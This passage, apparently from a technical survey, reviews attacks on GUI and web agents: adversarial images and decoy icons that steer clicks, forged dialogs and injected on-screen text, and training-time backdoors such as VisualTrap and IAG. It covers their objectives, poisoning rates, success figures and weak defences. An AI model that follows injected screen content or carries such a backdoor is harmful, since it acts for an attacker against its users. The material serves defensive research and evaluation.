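Attackers don't need to know the exact JPEG quality a defence uses. Lin and colleagues also tested perturbations limited to 8 on questions about text in photographs. When the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 70.6%. When the attacker added an image prepared for qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 58.5%. The defence had worked partly because its quality setting was outside the range the attacker expected.

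Compression doesn't always help much even against an attacker who ignores it. In Han and colleagues' web-agent experiments, JPEG at quality 75 reduced the attack's success only from 91.9% to 75.2%, and blur reduced it to 82.5%. They had optimised each image over many page layouts, which may have made it sturdier, and their agents only had to name a label. Random noise as strong as the attack was more effective, cutting success to 45.7%, but clean accuracy also fell from 100% to 58.5%. (It starts at 100% because the test used only tasks that the agents completed correctly without an attack.)

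Diffusion purification is a stronger form of processing. The defender adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses an image-generating network to remove the noise. Seip and Hein dismissed this as too slow for agents. Lin and colleagues developed a version that takes about one second per pass over a shop page, although their procedure combines four passes. It kept the agent's accuracy on attacked pages at 87.5% and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3 points. Against an attacker who optimised through the purifier, accuracy fell to 57.5%, compared with 80.8% for a variant that added more noise and lost 5.3 points on clean pages. A longer attack might lower these figures. In a check on 20 pages with a related purifier, tripling the number of steps and adding a restart reduced accuracy by another 15 points.

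Purification must preserve small details to be useful for grounding. Many purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Processing the image in tiles at its original size reduced the loss to 4.0 points. Their agents chose products and answered questions, so the effect on click coordinates remains to be measured.

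Defences that work through the agent's instructions or monitor its actions were less effective. Seip and Hein asked agents to reflect on their choice before acting, which lowered the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL but barely changed it on GLM-4.6V. Han and colleagues tried three existing tools that check for injected text, inconsistent image descriptions or risky actions, and the attack still succeeded at least 86.5% of the time. An action monitor has little to flag because choosing a product is an ordinary action.

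Han and colleagues also tried to deny the attacker a fixed target by giving every page element a new random label at each step. The attack's success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents could no longer use the labels reliably, and their clean accuracy fell to 15.9%. For a model that outputs coordinates, a comparable defence would add a random margin to the screenshot and subtract it from the predicted coordinates, so that a value such as 512 no longer refers to the same place each time. This should hinder targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, though an attacker could respond by optimising over many margins.

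## Decoys and web pages: telling distraction from control

A cluttered screen can make a model miss the right button without letting anyone choose where it clicks instead. To show that an attacker controls the model's clicks, researchers need to find that clicks land on the attacker's chosen location more often than they would from confusion alone. This is easier to test with visible decoys than with faint perturbations, because researchers can compare a carefully chosen decoy with a random one.

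### Chosen icons and random icons

Yang and colleagues made this comparison in April 2026 by pasting ordinary interface icons with harmless content into screenshots. The attacker needs to see only where the model clicks, not its gradients. An attack meets their L1 criterion if the model misses its target, and the stricter L2 if the model clicks an added icon.

The study covers 885 tasks and 19 models from eight families, with up to 15 attempts per task. The control pastes random icons at random places that don't touch the requested element. A single icon can cover up to 4% of the screen, so a stray click could land on one by chance.

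For two models, the attempts continued after the first miss. The table shows how often each model missed at least once and what it did in later attempts.

| Model and icons | Tasks with a miss | Later attempts that missed (L1) | Later attempts that hit an added icon (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, random | 7.58% | 57.94% | 0.75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, chosen | 32.99% | 58.20% | 22.73% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, random | 23.36% | 35.42% | 0.45% |
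| GUI-Owl-7B, chosen | 50.96% | 52.14% | 15.95% |

On UI-TARS, the miss rate alone doesn't show the effect of choosing icons after the first success. Later attempts missed about equally often with random and chosen icons, but about 39% of the misses with chosen icons landed on an added icon, compared with about 1% with random ones.

The equal miss rates are partly a result of selection, because they cover only tasks that had already produced a miss (about 292 for the chosen icons and 67 for the random ones). The control draws new icons for every attempt, so a model that keeps missing was probably already unreliable on that task. Chosen icons tend to stay on the screen from one round to the next, so the later attempts aren't independent trials, although the paper calls them that.

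Some misses would also happen without added icons, since GUI-Owl's accuracy on the same clean screenshots ranged from 95.59% to 100% across three runs. This variation doesn't explain the gap in L2, because it wouldn't make the model click on added icons in particular.

The icons' appearance seems to account for most of these clicks. Position may explain some of them, because the chosen icons are usually near the requested element and a slightly misplaced click could land on one. When Yang and colleagues chose icons the same way but placed them at random, UI-TARS still clicked an added icon in 16.3% of tasks, compared with 23.7% when they chose the positions too.

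### What misses hide about the models

With the same set of icons, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS clicked an added icon at almost the same rate, 23.3% and 23.7%, but GUI-Owl missed in 51.7% of tasks and UI-TARS in 33.0%. Random icons alone made GUI-Owl miss about 16 percentage points more often than UI-TARS, so most of the difference in misses looks like general unsteadiness rather than greater vulnerability to attack.

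Some of the differences between small and large models also appear with random icons. OpenCUA-32B, an agent model, missed more often than its 7B version, at about 58% against 52%. With random icons, the two models missed 29% and 23% of the time, so the attack added about 28 points for both. In the Qwen3-VL family, misses fell from about 38% for the smallest model to 25% for the largest, and nearly two-thirds of that improvement also appears with random icons. Subtracting the random-icon rate is crude, because some tasks would produce a miss either way, but it shows the effect of the attacker's choices better than the raw rate does.

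Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest of the 19 models to mislead. Icons chosen for their effect on UI-TARS made Claude miss at least once in 22.24% of tasks, against 3.23% for random icons. It clicked an added icon in 15.3% of tasks, or about seven in ten of those with a miss. These rates cover all 15 attempts, and the miss rate after the first three was 7.03%. Yang and colleagues told the model to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for an agent that reasons before it clicks.

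### Is a click on a decoy a targeted success?

Yang and colleagues describe L2 as "targeted confusion". It fits the definition of a targeted attack in a narrow sense, because the icons are in place before the model answers, so the set of outputs that count as hits is fixed for that attempt.

But the attacker doesn't choose a destination in advance. The search stops at any miss, even one far from every icon, and gives no extra score for hitting an icon. Among failed attempts, it ranks highest the one that moved the click furthest from the requested element. Several icons can also be on the screen at once, and a click on any of them counts as a hit.

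A search that rewarded hits would probably raise the L2 rate. But the attacker in L2 may put an icon almost anywhere, which is easier than moving the click to an existing "Delete" button, and L2 provides no evidence about that harder task. The icons are also only pixels on a static screenshot. On a real screen, a click on one would go to whatever program element lay beneath it, unless the attacker could add a working element.

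L2 is therefore good evidence that an attacker can attract clicks to an object they added. It is not comparable with the targeted rates of Ran and Zhao, because their targets were elements already on the screen.

### Control without a miss

The benchmark *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives phone agents a choice among several items, such as restaurants or hotels, and designates one as the attacker's target before the run. The attacker can change only visible content such as titles and pictures, usually by adding text that tells the agent what to choose. Each attacked run has a clean counterpart with the same instruction and random seed. The attack succeeds if the agent picks the target in the attacked run but not in the clean one.

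One agent in the study, built on Qwen2.5-VL, picked an item in 42.0% of clean runs and 72.4% of attacked ones. Its share of acceptable choices also rose, from 28.4% to 46.9%. The agent seemed to improve on both measures, although the attack succeeded in 45.8% of runs. The attacked agents searched and filtered less and chose an item sooner, which turned many unfinished runs into finished ones. The trend also appears in other models. The study tested seven, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

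A model can make more acceptable choices under attack because the attacker's item is sometimes an acceptable answer. If a user asks for any hotel in a city, every hotel on the list is acceptable, including the attacker's, so a targeted attack can succeed without causing an error. An evaluation that measured only lost accuracy would not detect this attack.

The paired design still counts some chance hits as successes. Suppose an agent picks the target 20% of the time whether or not the screen has been altered. If the two runs were independent, it would pick the target in the attacked run but not in the clean one 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time. Sharing a random seed should reduce this, but the benchmark's success rate doesn't subtract the cases where the agent picks the target only in the clean run. Its weakest injected text scored between 6.4% and 21.5% in the commercial apps, and some of that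 may be ordinary variation.

### Accepting the request but missing the button

Where an agent clicks can also understate the attacker's control over it. In one desktop task in *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a forged login box interrupts an agent that is trying to open a database. The agent writes that it will click the box's "AUTHORIZE" button, then gives coordinates outside the button. The attack fails a test like L2 because the agent mislocated the button, even though it had accepted the attacker's request.

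The benchmark also reports a broader rate than the click test, adding cases in which the agent accepts the request but misses the button, abandons its own task, or produces unusable output. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop screens, the click test gives 42.58% and the broader rate is 78.95%. Some of the 36-point difference comes from agents that were disrupted but not controlled.

Unlike harmless icons, forged dialogs contain requests, so their effect depends heavily on whether the agent has been instructed to comply. The benchmark's default desktop prompt included advice to trust on-screen prompts. Cui and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt without that advice and a safety prompt with an instruction to refuse malicious activity. The table shows how often agents clicked the attacker's button.

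| Model, desktop tasks | Default prompt | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.12% | 66.99% | 29.19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.58% | 37.32% | 17.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.68% | 65.07% | 20.10% |

All three models solved at least 78% of the clean desktop tasks, so inability to do them explains little of this. The large effect of the safety prompt suggests that much of the attack's success comes from models obeying its instructions. Such a prompt would help less against a harmless icon, which contains no instructions for the model to reject.

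Tests of other recent models mostly measure disturbance. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measures whether the agent completes its task, not whether it clicks a decoy. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet broke the benchmark's safety rules in 62% of shopping tasks with pop-ups, and in 41% with a different prompt. Neither paper repeats the comparison between chosen and random icons, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) appears to be the newest leading model with an L2 result.

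### When the label moves

Many web agents choose page elements from a list instead of outputting coordinates. The agent's software labels each element on the page, the model names a label, and the software has the browser click the matching element. *RealGUINoise* (2026) found no simple rule for whether this makes an agent harder to disturb. Visual clutter reduced the success of Claude Computer Use, which outputs coordinates, by 6.6%, and that of Browser-Use, which reads the page's structure as well as the screenshot, by 41.4%.

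An attack that targets a label can fail on a later visit, because the software reassigns labels each time the page loads. Suppose a shop lists four products, labelled A to D, and the attacker's product is B. The attacker alters the product's photo so that the model outputs "click B". On the next visit, the shop has reordered the list and the attacker's product is D. The model still outputs "click B", so the browser opens a competitor's product.

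In that case the attacker fully controls the model's words but has almost no control over its action. If the product is equally likely to appear in any of the four places, a fixed answer of "click B" selects it only one time in four. The other three clicks may still be wrong for the user, so they could count as untargeted successes. To control the action, the attacker needs the same photo to produce "B" on one page and "D" on another. The permuted attack on photographs poses a similar difficulty, because one fixed answer cannot work in every case.

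Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, avoided the problem by choosing a goal that doesn't depend on labels. Their attack, Chameleon, uses one altered image to make an agent issue a command to visit the attacker's web address. An address means the same thing on every page, so a fixed target is appropriate. The image must still work in different positions, among different content and with instructions the attacker has not seen.

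The tests covered four open models on simulated versions of six websites, with 1,200 unseen pages per site and a perturbation budget of 32/255. A response counted as a success only if it matched the target command exactly. Average success ranged from 16.62% on Qwen2-VL-7B to 50.07% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and was 32.60% on OS-Atlas-Base-7B. An agent is very unlikely to write the attacker's address by accident, so these matches are strong evidence of control even without a random-image baseline.

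Zhang and colleagues went beyond matching text and tested an executed action in a single sandbox demonstration, in which an agent had to open the first playlist on a copy of a music site. The agent opened the playlist when given the original image but went to the attacker's promotional page when given the altered one. One run shows that an altered image can redirect an agent, but not how often it does.

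### Judging an attack by what the browser does

Han and colleagues measure success by the browser's action throughout. Their attack, WebMirage (October 2026), alters one picture on a page, such as a product photo, and aims to make the agent click the item it belongs to under whatever label the item has at the time. They use three measures:

- Step success is the share of attacked decisions at which the browser carries out the intended action on the attacker's item.
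- Multi-step success is the share of whole tasks in which the agent chooses the item and then reaches the matching outcome, such as a purchase or a booking.
- The mis-trigger rate is the share of other decisions, where the item is visible but irrelevant to the request, at which the agent selects it anyway.

The main test includes only tasks that the agent completed without an attack, choosing an item other than the attacker's target. Each step success is therefore a change from a benign choice to the attacker's. The tests used a sandbox shop from the VisualWebArena benchmark and 13 public websites, with the altered picture inserted only in the researchers' own browser. The table compares WebMirage with an adapted version of Chameleon.

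| Agent | Tasks | Step success, Chameleon | Step success, WebMirage | Mis-trigger, Chameleon | Mis-trigger, WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 1,710 | 16.7% | 90.0% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| WebVoyager | 1,710 | 17.9% | 85.4% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| VisualWebArena, elements listed as text | 540 | 18.4% | 96.2% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| VisualWebArena, elements marked on the screenshot | 540 | 16.6% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
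| Mean | | 17.4% | 91.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Chameleon was the strongest of the three earlier attacks in the comparison. Another steers the model's written reasoning towards the attacker's item without targeting the action, and it succeeded in only 8.9% to 15.6% of cases. As with the missed "AUTHORIZE" button, an attack that influences what a model writes may not change its actions.

The comparison disadvantages Chameleon more than the averages suggest. Han and colleagues replaced its original goal, a web address, with a fixed click on one label, which introduced a weakness that the original goal avoids. They also halved its budget to 16/255, the same as WebMirage's. The 17.4% measures how well a fixed-label attack controls clicks, so it is not a fair summary of how Chameleon performs at its own task.

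Changing labels don't explain the whole gap either. The averages come from pages whose layout and contents were used to optimise the attacks, and Chameleon did poorly even on those. Han and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that Chameleon reproduce the model's entire answer, including text that the agent's software discards. But when they imposed the same requirement on WebMirage, it still averaged 70.4%, so some other difference between the attacks must also contribute to the gap.

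A picture that attracted every click would score high on both step success and mis-triggers. WebMirage's low mis-trigger rate indicates that its pictures mostly took effect when the item could plausibly satisfy the request, so the attack swayed the choice among similar candidates. Moving a click from "Cancel" to "Buy" might be considerably harder. The paper gives no mis-trigger rate for unaltered pictures, so some of the 2.4% may be ordinary mistakes.

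Once the agent had chosen the attacker's item, it nearly always completed the task. On SeeAct, multi-step success was 86.9%, only 3.1 points below step success. Of the 265 runs that failed after the choice, 43% needed a login, 32% hit a blocking pop-up, 15% had page-loading trouble, and in only 9% did the agent stray from the task on its own.

### How far the web result reaches

New page arrangements weakened WebMirage only slightly. When the item appeared in a different place or among different neighbours, step success fell by 1.6 to 4.8 points on shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on a home-services site. Chameleon's success rate never exceeded 12.5% on such pages. In a harder test on retail pages, with new neighbours and three changes of position, WebMirage averaged 80.0%. Rewording the user's request lowered WebMirage's success from 94.1% to 89.8%.

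The size of the picture mattered more. Step success averaged 62.8% when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. In Ran and Zhao's experiments, the size of the target made little difference, but their attacker could alter the entire screenshot. On a web page, the attacker can change only the pixels of one picture, so a small picture also gives the attacker fewer pixels to perturb.

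These rates assume that the attacker has white-box access to the agent's code and the model's weights while preparing the picture, and controls only the picture after that. The six models are CogVLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, two versions of LLaVA with 13 and 34 billion parameters, and one smaller model each from the Phi-3 and MiniCPM families. All are open models well behind the current leaders, and the pictures transferred poorly to unrelated model families. Han and colleagues also leave out agents that output coordinates. For those agents, the best evidence that an attacker can direct them to a destination fixed in advance is still Ran and Zhao's, which comes from single clicks on static screenshots.

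## Steering through a backdoor in the model

The attacks described so far change the model's input, not the model itself. An attacker who takes part in training can instead teach the model a hidden rule, called a backdoor, and activate it later by putting a trigger in the image. This attacker doesn't depend on the model already having a weakness within a small perturbation budget, because training creates one. But the model must also work normally without the trigger, or nobody will use it.

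### Two terms in one objective

Write θ for the model's weights and I ⊕ τ for an image that contains the trigger τ. If y is the text of the correct location and y* the text of the location the attacker wants, the general objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\tau}\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid I, q)\big]}_{\text{clean}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid I \oplus \tau, q)\big]}_{\text{triggered}}$$

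The triggered term is the targeted likelihood loss of the PGD attacks, averaged over a training set instead of computed for one image. The clean term is the ordinary grounding loss, and λ balances the two. Without the clean term, the model could treat every image as if it contained the trigger, and routine testing would expose the backdoor. Some attackers fix the trigger in advance and optimise only the weights, while others optimise both.

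Published attacks differ in how the attacker gains access to the training process. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker can only add poisoned examples to the training data. In *IAG*, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it for download. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026), the attacker is an outside party whom a user pays to adapt a detector to a small private dataset.

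Judging a backdoor takes three numbers. For boxes, *IAG* defines all of them at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered images on which the backdoored model's box has an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's box.
- Benign accuracy is the share of clean images on which the backdoored model's box has an IoU above 0.5 with the ground truth.
- Clean accuracy is the same share for a model without the backdoor.

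On RefCOCO's validation pictures, the backdoored InternVL-2.5-8B selected the attacker's chosen object in 66.9% of attacks. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 89.5%, compared with 90.3% for the original model. The largest loss of clean accuracy in the paper's full results was 4.2 points, for Ferret-7B on RefCOCO+ test B. The backdoored InternVL also did worse on MMBench, a general test of questions about images, scoring 78.4% against the original's 82.7%. Fine-tuning on any narrow task might cause a similar drop, so the lower score would hardly reveal the backdoor.

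### A click that follows the trigger

VisualTrap uses a small patch of noise on the screenshot as both the trigger and the target. The poisoned examples teach the model to return the patch's position whatever the instruction. By default, Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of the grounding examples, about 6,500. The table gives average results on ScreenSpot.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Benign accuracy | Clean model clicks trigger | Backdoored model clicks trigger |
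|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.0% | 71.6% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.0% | 78.7% | 2.0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.5% | 82.0% | 0.7% | 95.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 41.4% | 2.5% | 60.1% |

The clean models almost never click the patch, so nearly all the hits come from the backdoor. Success is high because the model can handle every case the same way, by ignoring the instruction, finding the patch and returning its position. It must still locate the patch precisely, and LLaVA-NeXT locates things badly even on clean screens. The poisoned examples contained no desktop screenshots, yet the two Qwen2-VL models clicked the patch on 96.7% and 97.9% of desktop screens.

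The backdoor also survived when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean phone and web tasks with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The 7B agent still went to the trigger in 86.0% to 91.4% of phone tests and 97.0% to 98.4% of web tests. When GPT-4o planned each action and the poisoned 7B model only located the element, the trigger captured 87.5% of web clicks and 41.6% of desktop clicks, so a sound plan gives little protection if the model that carries it out is poisoned. Ye and colleagues suspect the attack was weaker on desktop because the model shrinks high-resolution screenshots, and the patch with them.

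An attacker who uses VisualTrap can redirect clicks only to places where they can put the patch. For example, a seller can add the patch to a product picture, but normally not to another program's "Delete" button.

### A box that follows a name

*IAG* removes that restriction. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which a second network computes from the image and a description of the target. The attacker trains this network together with the grounding model, with an extra loss term that keeps the pattern faint. At test time the attacker can choose any object in the picture as the target, and computing the pattern adds at most 60 milliseconds. The table gives the results for InternVL-2.5-8B. The last column gives the paper's baseline of choosing an object at random.

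| Test data | Attack success | Benign accuracy | Clean accuracy | Random object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 66.9% | 89.5% | 90.3% | 8.1% |
| RefCOCO+ | 68.1% | 84.1% | 85.2% | 9.3% |
| RefCOCOg | 50.2% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 8.4% |
| Flickr30k Entities (photographs) | 45.8% | 80.3% | 81.9% | 5.0% |
| ShowUI (web screenshots) | 32.3% | 75.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% |

These rates are far below VisualTrap's, which the paper attributes to targets that were not in the training data. Its side experiment on question answering supports that explanation. There, the attacker's targets were 1,000 fixed sentences, all of which appeared in the poisoned training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B produced the attacker's sentence about 95% of the time, but returned the attacker's object on RefCOCO only 58.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because repeating a sentence requires no localisation.

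Ordinary grounding errors explain perhaps 10 points of InternVL's 33-point shortfall on RefCOCO. The targets come from the same annotations as the test phrases, so the model would have found about 89.5% of them if the user had asked for them directly. In the remaining cases, the trigger presumably failed to convey the target or to override the user's phrase. By the same reasoning, those failures account for about 43 points on ShowUI, where a page can contain hundreds of possible targets.

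A backdoor trained on RefCOCO succeeded on 53.7% of RefCOCOg's pictures, slightly more than one trained on RefCOCOg itself (50.2%), so new data doesn't seem to fully explain the failures. RefCOCOg's phrases are more than twice as long as RefCOCO's, and longer descriptions may be harder to convey through a faint pattern.

If the attacker names an object that isn't in the picture, the model's accuracy on the user's request falls by more than 50 points on every dataset. So even when steering fails, the attack can still move the prediction away from the object the user asked for.

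### A label that changes or an object that vanishes

Open-vocabulary detectors take a list of category names and return a labelled box for every matching object. Raj and Arora attacked two such detectors, Grounding DINO and GLIP, through prompt tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added inputs (about 0.2 million parameters for Grounding DINO). The objective has the same clean and triggered terms, but λ is set to 1 and the detector's own loss replaces the text likelihood.

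In the relabelling attack, a patch on an object makes the detector assign that object to the attacker's chosen category. The box stays where it was, but a request for "bus" also returns a motorcycle with the patch on it. The disappearance attack is a form of suppression in which the patch makes the detector miss an object of the chosen category. The table gives Grounding DINO's results, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show average precision on the chosen category for the disappearance attack. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well the detector places its boxes and ranks them by confidence.

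| Dataset | Validation images | Objects relabelled | Precision, no trigger | Precision, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 | 79% | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Aquarium | 127 | 88% | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Aerial drone | 15 | 83% | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| Shellfish | 116 | 75% | 58.4 | 6.9 |
| Thermal | 41 | 92% | 63.9 | 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 100% | 80.4 | 26.3 |

The mushroom result is based on five images, and in the example Raj and Arora show, the detector mislabels the mushroom even without the patch.

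The success rate for disappearance was 100% on five datasets and 90% on the sixth, but this rate alone is weak evidence that the trigger works. A weaker version of the attack, which tuned only the text side, also scored 100% on Vehicles, although precision for buses was 78.57 both with and without the trigger. The success test ignores any box with a confidence of 0.5 or less, so an attack can pass by lowering the detector's confidence for all buses, even if the trigger has no effect. Raj and Arora therefore also require a large drop in precision when the trigger is present.

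The choice of clean model matters here too. On Vehicles, the detector with the relabelling backdoor had an average precision of 64.9 across all categories. This was lower than the 66.8 of a clean adaptation that tuned only the text, but higher than the 61.5 of the detector before adaptation, so a user who compared it only with the earlier detector might think the adaptation had gone well.

Raj and Arora also trained the detector to report an object that doesn't exist, in a box of fixed size around the trigger. The attack succeeded 94.4% of the time at an IoU of 0.5. Like VisualTrap, it ties the box's location to the patch, and its success rate is similar.

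### Why image-only steering scored 5.4%

To show that the backdoor is necessary, *IAG* includes a PGD attack on the image alone. On RefCOCO with the clean InternVL-2.5-8B, it hit the target 5.4% of the time, against 66.9% for the backdoor. Gao and colleagues' perturbations of RefCOCO's validation pictures put 27.87% of MiniGPT-v2's boxes on another object and 62.12% on a fixed corner. The two tests differ in almost every setting:

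| | PGD test in *IAG* | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, on the 0-to-255 scale | 8 | 16 |
| Steps | 50 | 100 |
| Step size | 0.16 | 1 |
| Model | InternVL-2.5-8B | MiniGPT-v2, 7B |
| Target | Another object in the picture | The next object, or a fixed corner |

The step size looks like the most serious handicap. Fifty steps of 0.16 add up to exactly 8, the most a pixel is allowed to change, so a pixel reaches that limit only if all fifty steps go in the same direction. If 35 go up and 15 go down, the pixel ends 3.2 from where it started. Gao and colleagues used larger steps, so a pixel could change direction far more often and still reach the limit.

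The smaller budget is a less likely explanation. Ran and Zhao still steered 40% of clicks on OS-Atlas and 56% on UGround with a budget of 8 and their place-weighted loss. Their whole-answer loss did far worse even with twice that budget, so the choice of loss may matter a good deal. The paper gives the steps and budget of its PGD attack but not the loss. Its models write the object's name before the box, so an attack using a loss over the whole answer would partly optimize for those words.

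The PGD attack's 5.4% may not reflect any steering. It is lower than the paper's 8.1% for a random object, and MiniGPT-v2 returned the next object's box for 5.69% of the same dataset's phrases with no attack. PGD did have some effect on Flickr30k Entities, where it reached 15.4%, three times the random baseline for that dataset. The experiment shows that a backdoor beats a weak image-only attack. Rerunning PGD with larger steps and a loss on the coordinate digits would show how much of the gap is due to that weakness.

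### Defences

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes four general defences against backdoors: removing suspicious training examples, reconstructing the trigger, filtering inputs while the model runs, and pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean data. Many of these methods look for one fixed pattern or one fixed output, but a grounding backdoor may have neither.

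*IAG* tested eight defences, and none came close to stopping the attack. These are results for InternVL on RefCOCO:

| Defence | Attack success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| Spectral Signature, which looks for outliers in the training data | 66.8% | 89.4% |
| Median filter on the image | 66.9% | 89.1% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Retraining on clean data | 63.6% | 88.8% |
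| Reducing weights to 8 bits | 66.2% | 89.5% |
| PAR, a repair method for image-text models | 66.1% | 88.8% |

JPEG compression at the same quality nearly eliminated steering in Ran and Zhao's experiments, where the model had not been trained to respond to the perturbation. Against the backdoor, it lowered attack success by less than nine points and benign accuracy by more than fourteen. The drop in accuracy is puzzling because on RefCOCOg, which also uses COCO photographs, compression lowered benign accuracy by only 2.6 points and attack success by 8.8.

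Retraining on clean data also gave mixed results against VisualTrap. When the poisoned training had changed only the language model, fine-tuning on clean grounding data equal to 30% of the original set cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 40%. When the poisoned training had changed the vision encoder, even 50% had little effect. Ye and colleagues note that retraining all the weights might erase the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

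As a defence, Raj and Arora changed the category name from "Bus" to "A Bus", which cut relabelling from 79% to 4% and lowered clean precision by only two points. However, changing it to "Buses" left relabelling at 71%, and an attacker could train on several wordings to get around this. Blanking out half of the image patches was a much worse defence, since it left attack success at 63% and reduced clean precision from 64.9 to 43.9.

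*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a newer approach, checks each action just before the agent carries it out. It builds on the observation that a clean agent's choice depends on its instruction. The detector substitutes instructions that name other elements on the screen and measures how far the model's internal state moves. It also blurs regions of the screen to find one with an unusually strong influence. It sends any alarm to a human operator, together with the suspect region. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need the model's weights and two sets of clean examples, one to learn what normal internal states look like and another of about 400 to calibrate the alarm.

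Kou and colleagues set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on at most 1% of clean steps. On a backdoor much like VisualTrap's, the detector caught 96.2% of hijacked steps, while a simpler check that only measures how unusual the internal state is caught 53.2%. On OS-Atlas-Base-7B, which was not used to develop the detector, the detector caught 88.3% and the simpler check 30.1%. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would still set off at least one in about 18% of clean twenty-step tasks. Halving the permitted rate reduced detection of the VisualTrap-like backdoor from 96.2% to 70.2%.

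Kou and colleagues did not test the detector on IAG. The closest attack they tested put a faint pattern over the whole screen, and the detector caught 89.8% of the hijacked steps, about the same as the simpler check. That pattern was the same on every screen, while IAG's changes with the image and the target. But IAG's model also ignores the user's phrase, so the instruction test might still catch the attack.

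Judging actions by whether they look reasonable is less promising. Kou and colleagues report that a language-model judge caught nearly all fixed-action backdoors, but flagged 38% of actions from *AdapAction*, a backdoor that chooses a malicious action to suit the current screen, and 28% of clean actions. A defender who knows the attack can do better. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) presents a backdoor on phone agents' actions with up to 99.7% attack accuracy, which a defence designed specifically for it reduced to 22.1%. However, someone who downloads a model from a public site usually doesn't know which attack to defend against.
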